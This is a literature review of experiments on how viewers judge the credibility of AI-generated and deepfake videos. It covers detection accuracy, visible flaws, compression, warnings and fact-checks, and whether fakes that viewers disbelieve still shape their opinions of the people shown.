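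The two measures also overlap, because credibility is partly a rating of how "authentic" the video is. A viewer who thinks somebody has altered a video is unlikely to call it authentic, even if she accepts every claim in it. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the questionnaire itself.

The study's design could also explain a small part of the correlation. The figure of −0.40 combines all four groups, and the people who watched the full fake were more suspicious and gave lower ratings. This would produce a negative correlation even if suspicion and belief were unrelated among people who watched the same video. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that differences between the groups account for no more than about 0.06 of the 0.40. Most of the correlation comes from differences among people who watched the same video, and the other explanations apply to those differences.

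Comparing the versions also gives some reason to doubt that suspicion explains most of the lost credibility. If it did, the versions that raised the most suspicion should have lost the most credibility. The weaker ghosting in Study II increased the share of people who said yes by 53 percentage points, with no significant loss of credibility. The full deepfake increased that share by 40 points and lowered credibility by half a point on the scale. Perhaps viewers saw the ghosting as a silly filter, which alters a video but isn't meant to deceive. In that case, credibility depends on the kind of alteration people suspect, which a yes-or-no question can't capture.

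The direct way to find out is to make a randomly chosen group of viewers suspicious. Liu and Lu (2026) did something close to this in *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*. They used Sora to make a video explaining the Pomodoro Technique, a method for managing study time. A random half of 617 students saw it with a prominent label saying that it was AI-generated. The label lowered ratings of the video's authenticity by about 0.2 on a seven-point scale. Trust fell by 0.13, which could easily be due to chance.

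Telling people that a video was synthetic made them see it as less authentic, but didn't clearly make them trust it less. The effect on trust was much weaker than the correlation of −0.40 might suggest. This result isn't decisive, because people who saw no label may have guessed that the video was AI-generated anyway, and viewers have little to lose by trusting a video about study habits. A label that exposed a video as an attempted fraud might reduce trust much more.

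Liu and Lu also varied the technical quality, showing some students a sharp version of the video and others a compressed, blurry one. Students noticed the difference, rating the picture and sound 5.55 in the sharp version and 4.55 in the blurry one, but neither authenticity nor trust changed significantly. Both versions contained the same AI-generated footage, so this comparison tests transmission degradation in a synthetic video. The result is useful because blur can also hide generation flaws, such as a sixth finger.

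*From AI labels to trust* (Fu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) and Liu and Lu's paper should count as one piece of evidence. Both report an experiment with 617 participants, a Sora video about the Pomodoro Technique and a label. The group sizes are identical, and the main coefficients match to the third decimal place. Two independent experiments would essentially never match this closely. *From AI labels to trust* also reports average authenticity ratings of 4.92 without the label and 4.21 with it, a gap too large to fit the coefficients. The direction of the label's effect seems fairly clear, but its size is less so.

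### Face swaps in China

Wegmann and colleagues used one talk and one presenter, while *What Looks Good and Familiar Seems Real* (2025), a survey experiment in China, used many more. The researchers took 12 real clips, each about a minute long, in which vloggers explained everyday topics such as health and technology. They made a synthetic version of each clip with a publicly available face-swapping tool, leaving the sound and the information unchanged. They also made nine deepfakes in which the speaker presented a debunked claim as fact. Each of the 298 participants watched 11 videos in total, including some of each kind, but never both a real clip and its synthetic version.

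The face swap had little effect. Participants rated the synthetic versions 0.10 points lower than the real clips on a seven-point scale of how real they seemed. Trust in the vlogger fell by 0.05, which was not significant. This is broadly consistent with Study III, in which a synthetic face with a real voice also did not significantly lower credibility.

However, the calculation may understate the harm. The researchers estimated the effect of the face swap while holding constant each viewer's opinion of the video's technical quality. If a badly blended face makes a video look poorly made, and viewers trust it less for that reason, the calculation removes that part of the effect. The resulting estimate compares real and synthetic clips that the viewer considers equally well made. A simple comparison of the averages would better test whether face swaps reduce credibility.

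The study's main finding is that when viewers rated a clip's technical quality one point higher, they also tended to rate it 0.57 points more real and to trust the vlogger 0.57 points more. The relationship was about as strong for synthetic clips as for real ones, and slightly stronger for the deepfakes that contained false claims.

This part of the study is correlational. Viewers judged how good each clip looked, and whether they believed a clip may have influenced that judgment, as it may have with Michalovich and Hershkovitz's science video. The random assignment in the Chinese study supports conclusions about real and swapped faces, but it can't show that better visual quality makes viewers more likely to believe a clip, because the study didn't show different participants sharper and poorer copies of the same one.

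If polish does make viewers believe a video, it seems to help honest and dishonest videos about equally. That would weaken the hope that viewers will apply stricter standards to synthetic footage, because they can do so only with videos they already suspect.

### Errors in newer AI video

None of these experiments varied the errors that make people laugh at AI video, such as a melting hand or a limb that bends the wrong way. The closest is *Psychological mechanisms linking AI hallucinations to user trust and behavioral intentions*, a study from November and December 2025 in which each of 408 people watched three five-second clips. Researchers made the clips with an image-to-video generator, keeping the scene and characters the same. They changed the parts of the prompt that described details and motion to produce one clip with few errors, one with more and one with many.

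| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Few errors | More errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed errors | 4.45 | 6.32 | 6.59 |
| Eeriness | 5.42 | 5.93 | 6.11 |
| Realism | 3.64 | 2.23 | 2.11 |
| Trust | 3.33 | 2.01 | 1.92 |

In this experimental part of the study, trust fell by 1.32 points from the first clip to the second, a large drop (*d* of about 0.8). It barely fell further with the third clip. The researchers call this a "cliff-like" collapse, in which viewers tolerate errors up to a threshold and then lose trust all at once.

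The results could have a simpler explanation than a threshold. The second clip already scored 6.32 out of 7 for noticeable errors, so the third could hardly score much higher, and trust was by then close to the bottom of its scale. The first two clips differed much more than the last two did, and three clips are too few to show whether there is a threshold or where it lies.

A more serious difficulty is that a low trust score in this study means little more than "this looks bad". Participants rated whether the visuals of "this AI-generated video" were reliable, natural and worthy of trust, so they knew that the clips were synthetic. They were also told to judge whether the video looked natural and whether it contained abnormal details, and the clips made no claim that they could believe or reject. Low scores therefore don't show that somebody who came across a clip in a news feed would doubt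 that the event had happened.

The participants were also unusually good at spotting errors. Nearly 94% had a background in design, visual media or film, and 89% were between 18 and 24. They rated even the best clip below the midpoint for trust and gave it an eeriness score of 5.42. There was no real footage for comparison, so we can't tell how much of these ratings came from the errors and how much from knowing that the clip was AI-generated.

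The rest of the study is correlational. To test whether errors reduce trust by making a video eerie or by making it unrealistic, the researchers averaged each person's ratings across the three clips and statistically modeled how the averages predicted one another. Realism predicted trust very strongly, with a coefficient of 0.86, while eeriness hardly did, at −0.08. They concluded that judgments of realism matter far more than eeriness.

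Averaging removes the comparison between clean and flawed clips. The model instead compares people who tend to give high ratings with people who tend to give low ones, so the earlier problem of suspicion and distrust returns. The realism and trust questions are also very similar. One realism item asked whether the video's movements and presentation seemed "natural and credible", and one trust item asked whether its characters looked "natural and trustworthy". We should expect answers to such similar questions to go together, so the result is weak evidence that uncanniness explains why people distrust flawed video.

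Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also ran randomized experiments, with 518 people, in *Assessing the perceived credibility of deepfakes*. The video characteristics they varied were definition, length and editing, which are production features that real videos also have.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the visible flaws in clips from a current text-to-video model and measures whether viewers believe what the clips show. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. A researcher could generate many clips of the same burning warehouse, keep one with no visible errors and several with different errors, and show each to a different group without saying where the footage came from. The main question for viewers would be whether they believe the warehouse burned down.

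## When do viewers miss the flaws, or distrust video that is real?

A visible flaw, such as a melting hand, lowers trust only if the viewer notices it and takes it as a sign that the video is fake. Viewers often do neither. In recent tests that asked people outright whether a clip was real, they typically mistook about four in ten generated clips for real and judged about a third of the real ones to be fake. People miss more generated clips when they aren't asked whether the video is real.

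### How often people catch a generated clip

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) used Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney to make 21 clips of everyday scenes, such as people cooking or glaciers melting. They paired each clip with real footage of the same topic. In November 2025, 973 American adults each watched 18 clips, half of them AI-generated, and never saw both versions of a topic.

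Participants were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61.5% of the generated clips and 63.5% of the real ones. The researchers had screened the generated clips for realism, as a careful forger would, so people were judging fairly good output. But the clips had no sound, which removed any clues in the voices.

Viewers miss some types of AI-generated video more often than others. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, in *Synthetic Realities* (2026), had 87 people label clips "real" or "AI-generated". The participants recognized 79% of the clips that a generator had animated from a still image, but only 49% of those made by outpainting, which extends a video beyond its original edges, and 43% of those made from a text prompt. They labeled the other 57% of the text-to-video clips real, not far below the 64% for real footage. The AI-generated clips came from three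 different generators, so the differences may reflect the generators as much as the methods.

Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, made the task harder by putting clips through simulated reposting on social media, changing the speed of some, and cropping the edges of others, because generated video may show its most visible flaws there. 212 students and 13 AI specialists judged 22 of these clips and got 54.7% right, about what they would have scored by calling every clip fake. The specialists did no better than the students, though 13 people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hany Farid, a professor who builds tools for spotting deepfakes, now says he doesn't trust his own eyes, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). That is one expert's opinion, but it fits these results.

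*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) is more relevant to disinformation. Twenty reviewers watched real and generated footage of crises and could also answer "uncertain". They did somewhat better than the viewers in the other studies, mainly because they labeled fewer real clips as generated.

| Study | Generated clips recognized | Real clips wrongly called generated |
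|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 61.5% | 36.5% |
| Sarfraz, Karim and Kim | 57% | 36% |
| Liu and colleagues | 44.5% | 33.1% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | 60.3% | 22.8% |

These figures come from different clips and different people, so small differences between the rows mean little. None of the studies varied the flaws themselves. A viewer who accepts a generated clip may have missed a visible error, or the clip may have had none.

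### Do people know how bad they are at this?

On average, participants in Xue and colleagues' study judged their own accuracy well. Before the test, they expected to get 62% right, almost exactly what they got, and their certainty about individual clips averaged 64%. They overrated only their rank, placing themselves 12.8 percentile points too high. Even this may be partly justified, because the researchers asked them to compare themselves with American adults in general but ranked them against one another. People who take online surveys may well be better than most at spotting AI video.

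The averages hide large errors in how individuals judged their own accuracy. The worst-scoring quarter of participants expected to get 59% right but got 45%, while the best-scoring quarter expected 64% and got 82%. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overrate themselves the most.

Luck probably explains much of it, though. With 18 clips each, people of identical skill would still have had scores with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was 14. So many people in the bottom quarter must have been unlucky rather than unskilled, and they couldn't have predicted their bad luck.

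Participants also rated how likely they would be to share each clip with family or friends. The more their certainty exceeded their accuracy, the more willing they were to share. Each standard deviation of excess certainty was associated with an increase of about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. When the researchers analyzed individual clips, they found the same relationship for clips that participants thought were real and the opposite for clips they thought were AI-generated.

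This is only a correlation, and a high score is ambiguous. The measure subtracts accuracy from certainty, so someone can score high by feeling very sure or just by being wrong a lot. Still, it suggests one way a flawed fake could spread, since a person who has missed the flaws and feels sure the clip is real has little reason to hesitate before sharing it.

### When nobody asks

All these tests give viewers an advantage over people scrolling through a feed, because the question tells them to look for signs of fakery. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2023), in *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence*, found that realistic viewing conditions made people worse at detecting deepfakes, while exaggerating the artifacts made them better. So people miss some flaws that they would recognize if the flaws were easier to see.

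The best evidence on unprompted viewers is from an older generation of fakes. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), published five experiments in *Nature Communications* with 2,215 participants. In the first, 501 people judged 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them invented. Depending on the format they got, their accuracy was:

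| Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% |
| Silent video, no subtitles | 64% |
| Sound only | 81% |
| Video with sound, no subtitles | 86% |

The words alone barely helped viewers spot the fakes, but the voice helped a lot. Voice actors had imitated the two presidents in these fakes. When the researchers switched to synthetic voices in the second experiment, viewers recognized 72% of the deepfakes, compared with 83% of the versions with actors. The synthetic voices dated from 2023, so the voice may well be a weaker clue now.

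In the fifth experiment, 200 people were asked "What comes to mind after watching the following video?" rather than whether the video was real. Only 32.4% of the responses to deepfake videos with sound expressed any suspicion that the speech was fake. Viewers who were asked directly had recognized the same synthetic-voice deepfakes 72% of the time.

Some viewers may have had suspicions they didn't write down. But the researchers included an obvious fake, in which a man's face and glasses change shape as he talks, and 86.5% of responses to that video did mention it. People volunteer their suspicions when the flaws are obvious enough, but they seem to overlook subtler ones, or think them unimportant, unless somebody raises the subject.

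### An implausible message prompts a search for flaws

Sometimes the message itself makes viewers wonder whether a video is fake. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, made three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker of the US House of Representatives. In one, she said that Republicans and Democrats should come closer together, much as the real Pelosi has done. In the other two, she attacked her own party or praised her opponents. All three used the same real footage, background and tone of voice, and viewers rated them as similar in quality.

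In one study, 601 Americans wrote down their thoughts about a video they had seen. The prompt did not mention authenticity. Nearly 70% of those who saw the plausible deepfake accepted it as authentic, compared with 38.5% of those who saw an implausible one. Only 11% doubted the plausible video or called it fake, compared with 39% for the implausible videos.

People also gave different reasons for doubting the implausible and plausible videos. Of those who doubted the implausible videos, 41.8% said the footage seemed artificial or manipulated, for instance because the lips didn't match the words, compared with 15.6% of those who doubted the plausible video. All the videos used the same technique, so the artifacts were probably about equally visible, although a different script could produce different errors around the mouth.

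Some viewers of the plausible video noticed something odd but attributed it to Pelosi rather than to the footage. "She looked a little weird, like she was saying this under duress," wrote one. Another thought she might have been forced to make the video at gunpoint. The most common complaint about the plausible video was that she was insincere. Stiff delivery is a typical flaw of synthetic faces, but people also expect it from a politician reading a script she doesn't believe.

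Other viewers judged the video fake without needing to see a flaw. One, evidently impressed by its quality, wrote "pretty good fake, though". This viewer presumably reasoned that Pelosi would never say those words, so somebody must have faked the video. So when a viewer says that an outrageous deepfake looked artificial, they may have decided it was fake before they noticed anything artificial about it.

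This can be true even if people rely more on how something is said than on what is said, as Groh and colleagues conclude. The message may prompt people to check a video, and the picture and sound may then supply the evidence. Two of Groh's clips fit this explanation. The real video that people most often called fake showed something surprising, a private aside from Barack Obama to Dmitry Medvedev, the Russian president at the time, caught by an open microphone. The deepfake that fooled the most people had Trump boasting of his phenomenal respect for women, and a boast from him is not surprising.

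*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which viewers' eye movements hardly depended on whether a video was generated, but did differ with whether they thought it was. In a clip with an error involving three balls, viewers who didn't recognize the clip as fake had looked more at other parts of the picture. They may have missed the error because they weren't looking at it, or viewers who already had doubts may have looked harder at the balls.

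The Pelosi results suggest that the choice of message can skew a study of artifacts. If an experimenter makes a politician appear to say something outrageous, viewers will inspect the footage unusually closely, and the flaws will seem to protect viewers more than flaws in a fake with a believable message would.

### How blur and compression hide artifacts

Most people see a video only after an app has compressed it. Compression software divides each frame into small blocks, keeps the broad shapes and throws away much of the fine detail. It also stores mainly what changes from one frame to the next. Many platforms reduce the resolution as well. A generated hand might be 200 pixels wide, with a seam where two fingers merge. If the video is shrunk to a quarter of its original width and height, the hand is 50 pixels wide, each finger is about ten, and the seam may be gone.

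Compression hides small errors more easily than large ones. It can obscure a merged fingertip or gibberish on a distant sign, but a man walking through a table will still be visible in a blurry copy.

Liu and colleagues showed that reposting can erase the subtler traces that detection software uses. They tested one of the best detectors of these traces on the same videos before and after simulated reposting. It performed well on the originals, but within five rounds of re-encoding it was little better than guessing. People mostly can't see these traces, however, so the result doesn't show how much harder reposting makes it for viewers to recognize AI-generated video.

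There is more direct evidence on resolution. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, showed 271 people silent five-second clips of real and synthetic faces, in high or low resolution. They averaged all the viewers' ratings of each clip and calculated how often a random fake looked more suspicious than a random real clip. The figure was 93% overall, and more than eight points better in high resolution than in low. (The 93% describes the pooled opinion of many viewers, so it overstates how well one person would do. Many of the face-animation tools were also several years old.)

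In experiments by Jin and colleagues, high-definition deepfakes deceived people more than lower-definition ones. This seems to contradict the idea that low resolution hides flaws, since the sharper deepfakes should then have been easier to catch.

One possible explanation is that sharpness makes artifacts easier to see but also makes a video look more professional, and people tend to trust a clear picture more than a poor one. The overall effect would then depend on how bad the artifacts are. A sharp picture would make a nearly flawless deepfake more believable, while a clumsy one may be more believable when blurred. The two studies also gave participants different tasks, since Hasan's were trying to spot fakes and Jin's were judging credibility. To test whether the effect of sharpness depends on the artifacts, a study would need to show clean and flawed fakes at both high and low resolution.

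Length may matter too. Jin and colleagues found that viewers had trouble spotting traces of editing in videos longer than 30 seconds. Viewers have more chances to see an error in a longer video, but they also have more to watch and may stop checking once they are following the story.

### The amateur look

Viewers may blame smoke for the blur in a picture of a fire, or blame a doorbell camera when a generated burglar's hand smears into the door frame. Shakiness and grain could even make footage look more authentic.

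That theory is reasonable, but it is supported mostly by opinion. VnExpress' *5 simple ways to spot a fake AI video* says fake bodycam and security-camera videos have multiplied because grainy footage helps hide AI flaws. Creative Bloq's *AI video is entering a truly troubling era* describes fake "caught on camera" moments as more worrying than Hollywood-quality clips, because they can spread before anyone questions them. Neither article is based on an experiment. VnExpress also advises readers to treat low resolution as a warning sign, since modern phones rarely record below 1080p. The graininess that hides flaws could also make an alert viewer more suspicious.

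Liu and colleagues found that two detectors that judge videos partly by their content caught fewer fakes when the clips showed war, crime, accidents, disasters or security-camera footage. Detection rates fell by 13 and 14 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the poor quality and chaotic motion of such scenes, which real footage of the same events shares. People might be fooled in the same way, but this test only covered software.

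Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows people the same generated event as both a polished news shot and a shaky phone clip. Jin and colleagues' result counts somewhat against the theory, since their sharper deepfakes were more deceptive. But viewers have no obvious reason to expect blur when a face is talking to the camera, as they would in footage of a burglar at night.

### The prime minister's sixth finger

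Viewers who learn to look for flaws will sometimes find them in real footage. On 12 March 2026, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave his first press briefing since the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The day before, someone had posted a video of a man resembling him lying on a mound of rubble. Fact-checkers at PolitiFact found signs that AI had generated that video, including two workers who seemed to merge and another who vanished.

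People then scrutinized the briefing, which was real, in the same way. They shared a screenshot in which Netanyahu's right hand seemed to have six fingers, and claimed that the video was AI-generated and that he was dead. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that these posts, with captions such as "Classic AI finger glitch", got millions of views.

Netanyahu's apparent sixth finger was a shadow on the side of his right hand, according to Thompson (2026) in *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*. The full video from the government's press office shows five fingers on each hand. The fact-checking site BOOM reported that Grok, the chatbot built into X, nevertheless labeled the footage AI-generated in replies to users and cited the six fingers as evidence.

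Viewers found a second supposed glitch when Netanyahu's shirt cuff appeared and disappeared in a live broadcast. Thompson's *Exposed Shirt Cuff Does NOT Prove Netanyahu Video Is AI Generated* (2026) explains that his jacket sleeve slid up when he extended his arm. Netanyahu eventually posted a "proof of life" video. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), said the episode showed that the risk of AI "cuts both ways".

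The people who spread the screenshot were right that six fingers suggest AI, but there was no sixth finger. Such mistakes are easier to make with a long video. A half-hour briefing at 30 frames a second contains 54,000 frames, and a shadow is likely to fall in an odd place in at least one of them. Blur adds to the problem because it can make a shadow look like a finger as easily as it can hide a real artifact. The rumour of his death also gave people a reason to look for flaws, as the implausible speeches did for Pelosi's viewers.

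The share of clips that are fake also affects how often viewers are right to call one fake. In Xue and colleagues' study, viewers recognized 61.5% of generated clips and mistook 36.5% of real ones for fakes. At those rates, a viewer who calls a clip fake would be right about 63% of the time if half of all clips were generated, but only about 16% of the time if one in ten were. Farid roughly estimates that half of widely viewed internet content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. This is his personal estimate, and the share surely varies from one feed to another.

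### Why lower trust doesn't mean sharper eyes

If viewers come to trust AI video less, they may have become better at spotting flaws, or they may have begun to doubt all video. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate *sensitivity* (the ability to tell real from fake) from *bias* (a general tendency towards one answer). A simple measure of sensitivity is the share of real clips people believe minus the share of fake clips they believe.

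Suppose a public campaign warns people about AI video, with these invented results:

| | Real clips believed | Generated clips believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 64% | 38% | 26 points |
| After the warning | 50% | 25% | 25 points |

Belief in the fakes fell by a third, but belief in real clips fell by about as many points, so viewers were no better at telling them apart. A researcher who showed people only the fakes could mistake the drop for better detection.

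Seeing a fake video can make viewers more suspicious of real ones. In their fifth experiment, Groh and colleagues showed some participants the obvious fake at the beginning and others at the end. Seeing it first raised suspicion of real speeches by 6.3 percentage points. Suspicion of deepfakes rose by 7.4 points, though that increase could be due to chance. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, found that realistic AI videos also made people doubt later videos, even when the researchers disclosed that the earlier ones were AI-generated.

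Low credibility ratings for generated video don't by themselves show that its artifacts protect viewers. The ratings may partly reflect general suspicion, since some of Wegmann and colleagues' viewers doubted even the untouched video. Experimenters can account for this by showing matched real footage to similar viewers under the same conditions. Only the extra distrust of the generated clips could be due to their artifacts.

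## Does a less credible video persuade less?

A video that viewers find less credible usually persuades them less, but the loss is often smaller than the drop in belief would suggest. In several experiments, people doubted a fake video but still thought worse of the person in it afterward. The researchers mostly created that doubt with warnings, fact-checks or implausible scripts, so their results are only indirect evidence about visible flaws such as a sixth finger.

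### Three fakes of Ursula von der Leyen

Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed each of 802 Austrian adults one Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Every post used footage from the same interview with Vatican News, in which she stresses the importance of Christian values in Europe. There were four versions:

- a real clip with an accurate caption
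- a decontextualized video, with the same footage under a caption claiming that she "openly admits" that only Christian refugees from Ukraine are welcome
- a cheapfake, with the same false caption and with sound from other interviews, in which she really did say that Christian refugees are welcome
- a deepfake, again with the false caption, in which a voice imitator says that refugees of this religion are particularly welcome and an app called Reface moves her lips to match

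Participants then rated the post's credibility, their agreement with the false claim that she wants the EU to give preference to Christian refugees, and her integrity. All three scales ran from 1 to 7.

| Version | Credibility | Agreement with the false claim | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Decontextualized video | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
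| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The paper prints 2.37 for the deepfake's credibility. Its own effect sizes and confidence intervals all fit 2.73, so somebody probably swapped two digits.)

The deepfake scored a full point lower for credibility than the real clip (*d* = 0.63), but its viewers agreed more with the false claim (*d* = 0.30) and rated her integrity half a point lower (also *d* = 0.30). The cheapfake was more credible than the deepfake and had a slightly larger effect on the false belief (*d* = 0.44), but its effect on her reputation could have been chance. The decontextualized video was the most credible of the three fakes and had the smallest effects, neither of them significant. The fakes' order by harm to her reputation was the reverse of their order by credibility.

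So a fake can have low credibility and still do damage. But the false belief was weaker than the word "misperception" suggests. The average of 4.01 is the middle of the scale, so the deepfake moved viewers from leaning against the claim to being undecided. Weikmann and colleagues measured this belief with a single question that resembled an earlier one about what the post had said, so some people may have been reporting the post's content rather than their own view. Three other false statements, about the EU in general, gained no significant support.

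The caption also complicates these results, because all three fakes had it. A false caption over real footage raised agreement by 0.40 points and the deepfake raised it by 0.54, a difference well within the margin of error. Much of the deepfake's effect on this belief may therefore have come from the caption, which is text and has no generation artifacts. The cheapfake is ambiguous because its sound included von der Leyen's own words, so a viewer who noticed the editing could still reasonably conclude that she had said them.

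Weikmann and colleagues also tested whether credibility explained the false belief, and found that it didn't. This is unsurprising, because the fakes lowered credibility while raising the false belief, and a loss of credibility is unlikely to make people believe something more. It would be more useful to know whether a better deepfake would have raised the false belief further. They think it might have, but couldn't test this because they had only one deepfake.

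### Fact-checks that correct the belief but not the damage

In 2021, Hameleers and three colleagues followed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands for a week. They published the results in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes the study. Americans saw either a genuine political address or a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. Dutch participants saw either a genuine address or a deepfake of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants. Both deepfakes used voice actors and had minor visual glitches.

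Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. The drop was largest among each politician's supporters, mainly because opponents' opinions could hardly go lower. The Pelosi video didn't persuade Americans of its political message, though, as those who saw it didn't become more sympathetic to the riot.

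Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check immediately after the video, which made them even less likely to believe the footage but did not improve their opinion of the politicians. A general warning about how to spot false news, shown before the video, had almost no effect. Americans who saw the deepfake twice thought even less of Pelosi, although they found the video no more believable the second time.

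Here the researchers themselves lowered belief with a fact-check and then measured opinion, and the result suggests that disbelieving a video doesn't necessarily undo its effect. But a fact-check comes after the video has made its impression, whereas viewers can see a flaw such as a warped mouth while they are still forming one, so a flaw might do more to prevent the effect than a correction can do to reverse it.

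The fake video may have done less harm than the gap between the groups suggests, because the comparison group watched a genuine address that may have improved their opinion of the politician. The damage had also mostly faded by the end of the week. A fake released the night before an election could still affect the vote, but a single video is a poor way to permanently ruin a politician.

An outrageous script makes viewers more suspicious of a deepfake, but it can also make the deepfake more harmful. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries, in which implausible deepfakes were again less credible than a plausible one but did more damage to the politician. This may be because an extreme statement is harder to believe but worse to be associated with. A propagandist who wants to damage a politician might therefore prefer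 the less believable video.

### Viewers who know that a video is fake

A warning before the video comes closer to the effect of a visible flaw, because it gives viewers a reason to doubt the video as they watch. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested such warnings in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. A control group saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession.

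The second experiment compared a general warning that deepfakes exist with a specific warning that this video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Participants rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

| What participants saw | Carter is guilty | The video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
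| Confession drowned out, no warning | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's. With the specific warning, the increase was 0.91 points, nearly two-thirds less, which suggests that belief in the video matters. But the remaining effect is hard to justify, since a fabricated confession is no evidence of guilt.

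The effect that remained after a warning also appeared among people who said the deepfake was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the 47 people who had received either warning and then said this. These people gave an average guilt rating of 0.43, which is 0.72 above the control group and about 30% of the deepfake's effect on unwarned viewers. The 30% is a rough estimate, because the 47 people selected themselves by accepting that the video was fake, and some unwarned viewers were suspicious anyway.

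In the group with the specific warning, 28 people recognized the video as a deepfake. Of these, 20 pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and 12 mentioned the warning. The warning presumably prompted some of them to look for defects. Still, of all the participants in these experiments, these viewers come closest to people who see a defect, conclude that the video is fake and are then asked what they believe.

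The general warning lowered the guilt rating almost as much as the specific one, although viewers who received it were no more likely to call the video a deepfake than those without a warning. So a video can lose much of its persuasive effect without viewers getting better at recognizing it as a deepfake, and it can still keep some of that effect when they do.

John Carter is fictional, and the video was nearly all that participants knew about him, which may have made the fake seem more persuasive than it would be in real life. Some participants may have answered as if the question were about the plot, as people watching a crime film might say that the villain did it. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although nothing in the participants' written explanations suggested it. The third experiment had the same problem, because it used an AI-generated video in which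 a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating a burger. Half of the 30 people who accepted the warning still relied on the video to conclude that she had done it.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with much larger groups in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which reports two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. Again, a warning reduced but did not eliminate the video's effect on judgments of guilt. Some remaining suspicion of the politician is easier to defend here, because the warning described the content only as "likely to be false".

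In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with convictions for fraud. The description affected judgments of guilt more than the warning did, but it had no effect on whether people thought the video was fake. Discrediting the witness and giving a warning together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

The first experiment may provide direct evidence about flaws. The researchers gave the witness either a British or an Indian accent, and the British participants found the Indian-accented version less fake and more convincing. Spearing and colleagues suspect that people hear the errors of a synthetic voice more easily in an accent they know well. If so, audible flaws weaken persuasion, but not by much. Accent accounted for about 1% of the variation in guilt judgments, while the warning accounted for about 13%.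 The two voices may also have differed in other ways.

Knowing that AI produced an argument may not change how persuasive it is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that AI-written messages shifted the views of 1,601 Americans by nearly 10 percentage points on policies such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Almost everybody believed the label that said who had written the message, but the label did not significantly affect how much their views changed. This is reasonable, because the quality of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, whereas a confession is worthless as evidence if nobody made it.

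### Video against text

If people had to believe a video to be persuaded by it, video should be much more persuasive than text, because people find video easier to believe. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues tested this with 7,609 Americans and 72 real clips in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021). One study used 48 political advertisements, and the other used 24 popular YouTube videos about Covid-19. For each message, a participant watched the clip, read a detailed transcript or saw nothing.

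The researchers asked separately about belief and persuasion. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, for instance, they asked whether he had really said it and whether public college should be free. The results below are in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Political advertisements | Covid-19 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video against text | +0.26 | +0.28 |
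| Agreement with the message, video against text | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, text against nothing | +0.07 | +0.14 |

Video's advantage was about three times as large for belief as for persuasion. This held for every clip, in the sense that the largest advantage in persuasion for any of the 72 was smaller than the smallest advantage in belief. (Some of that neatness comes from the statistical model, which pulls the estimates for individual clips towards the average.)

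Adding the last two rows gives the effect of video compared with nothing, which is about 0.15 for the advertisements and 0.25 for the Covid-19 videos. Text alone had roughly half that effect. So if a flaw made viewers treat a video as no better than a written claim, the video might still keep about half its effect.

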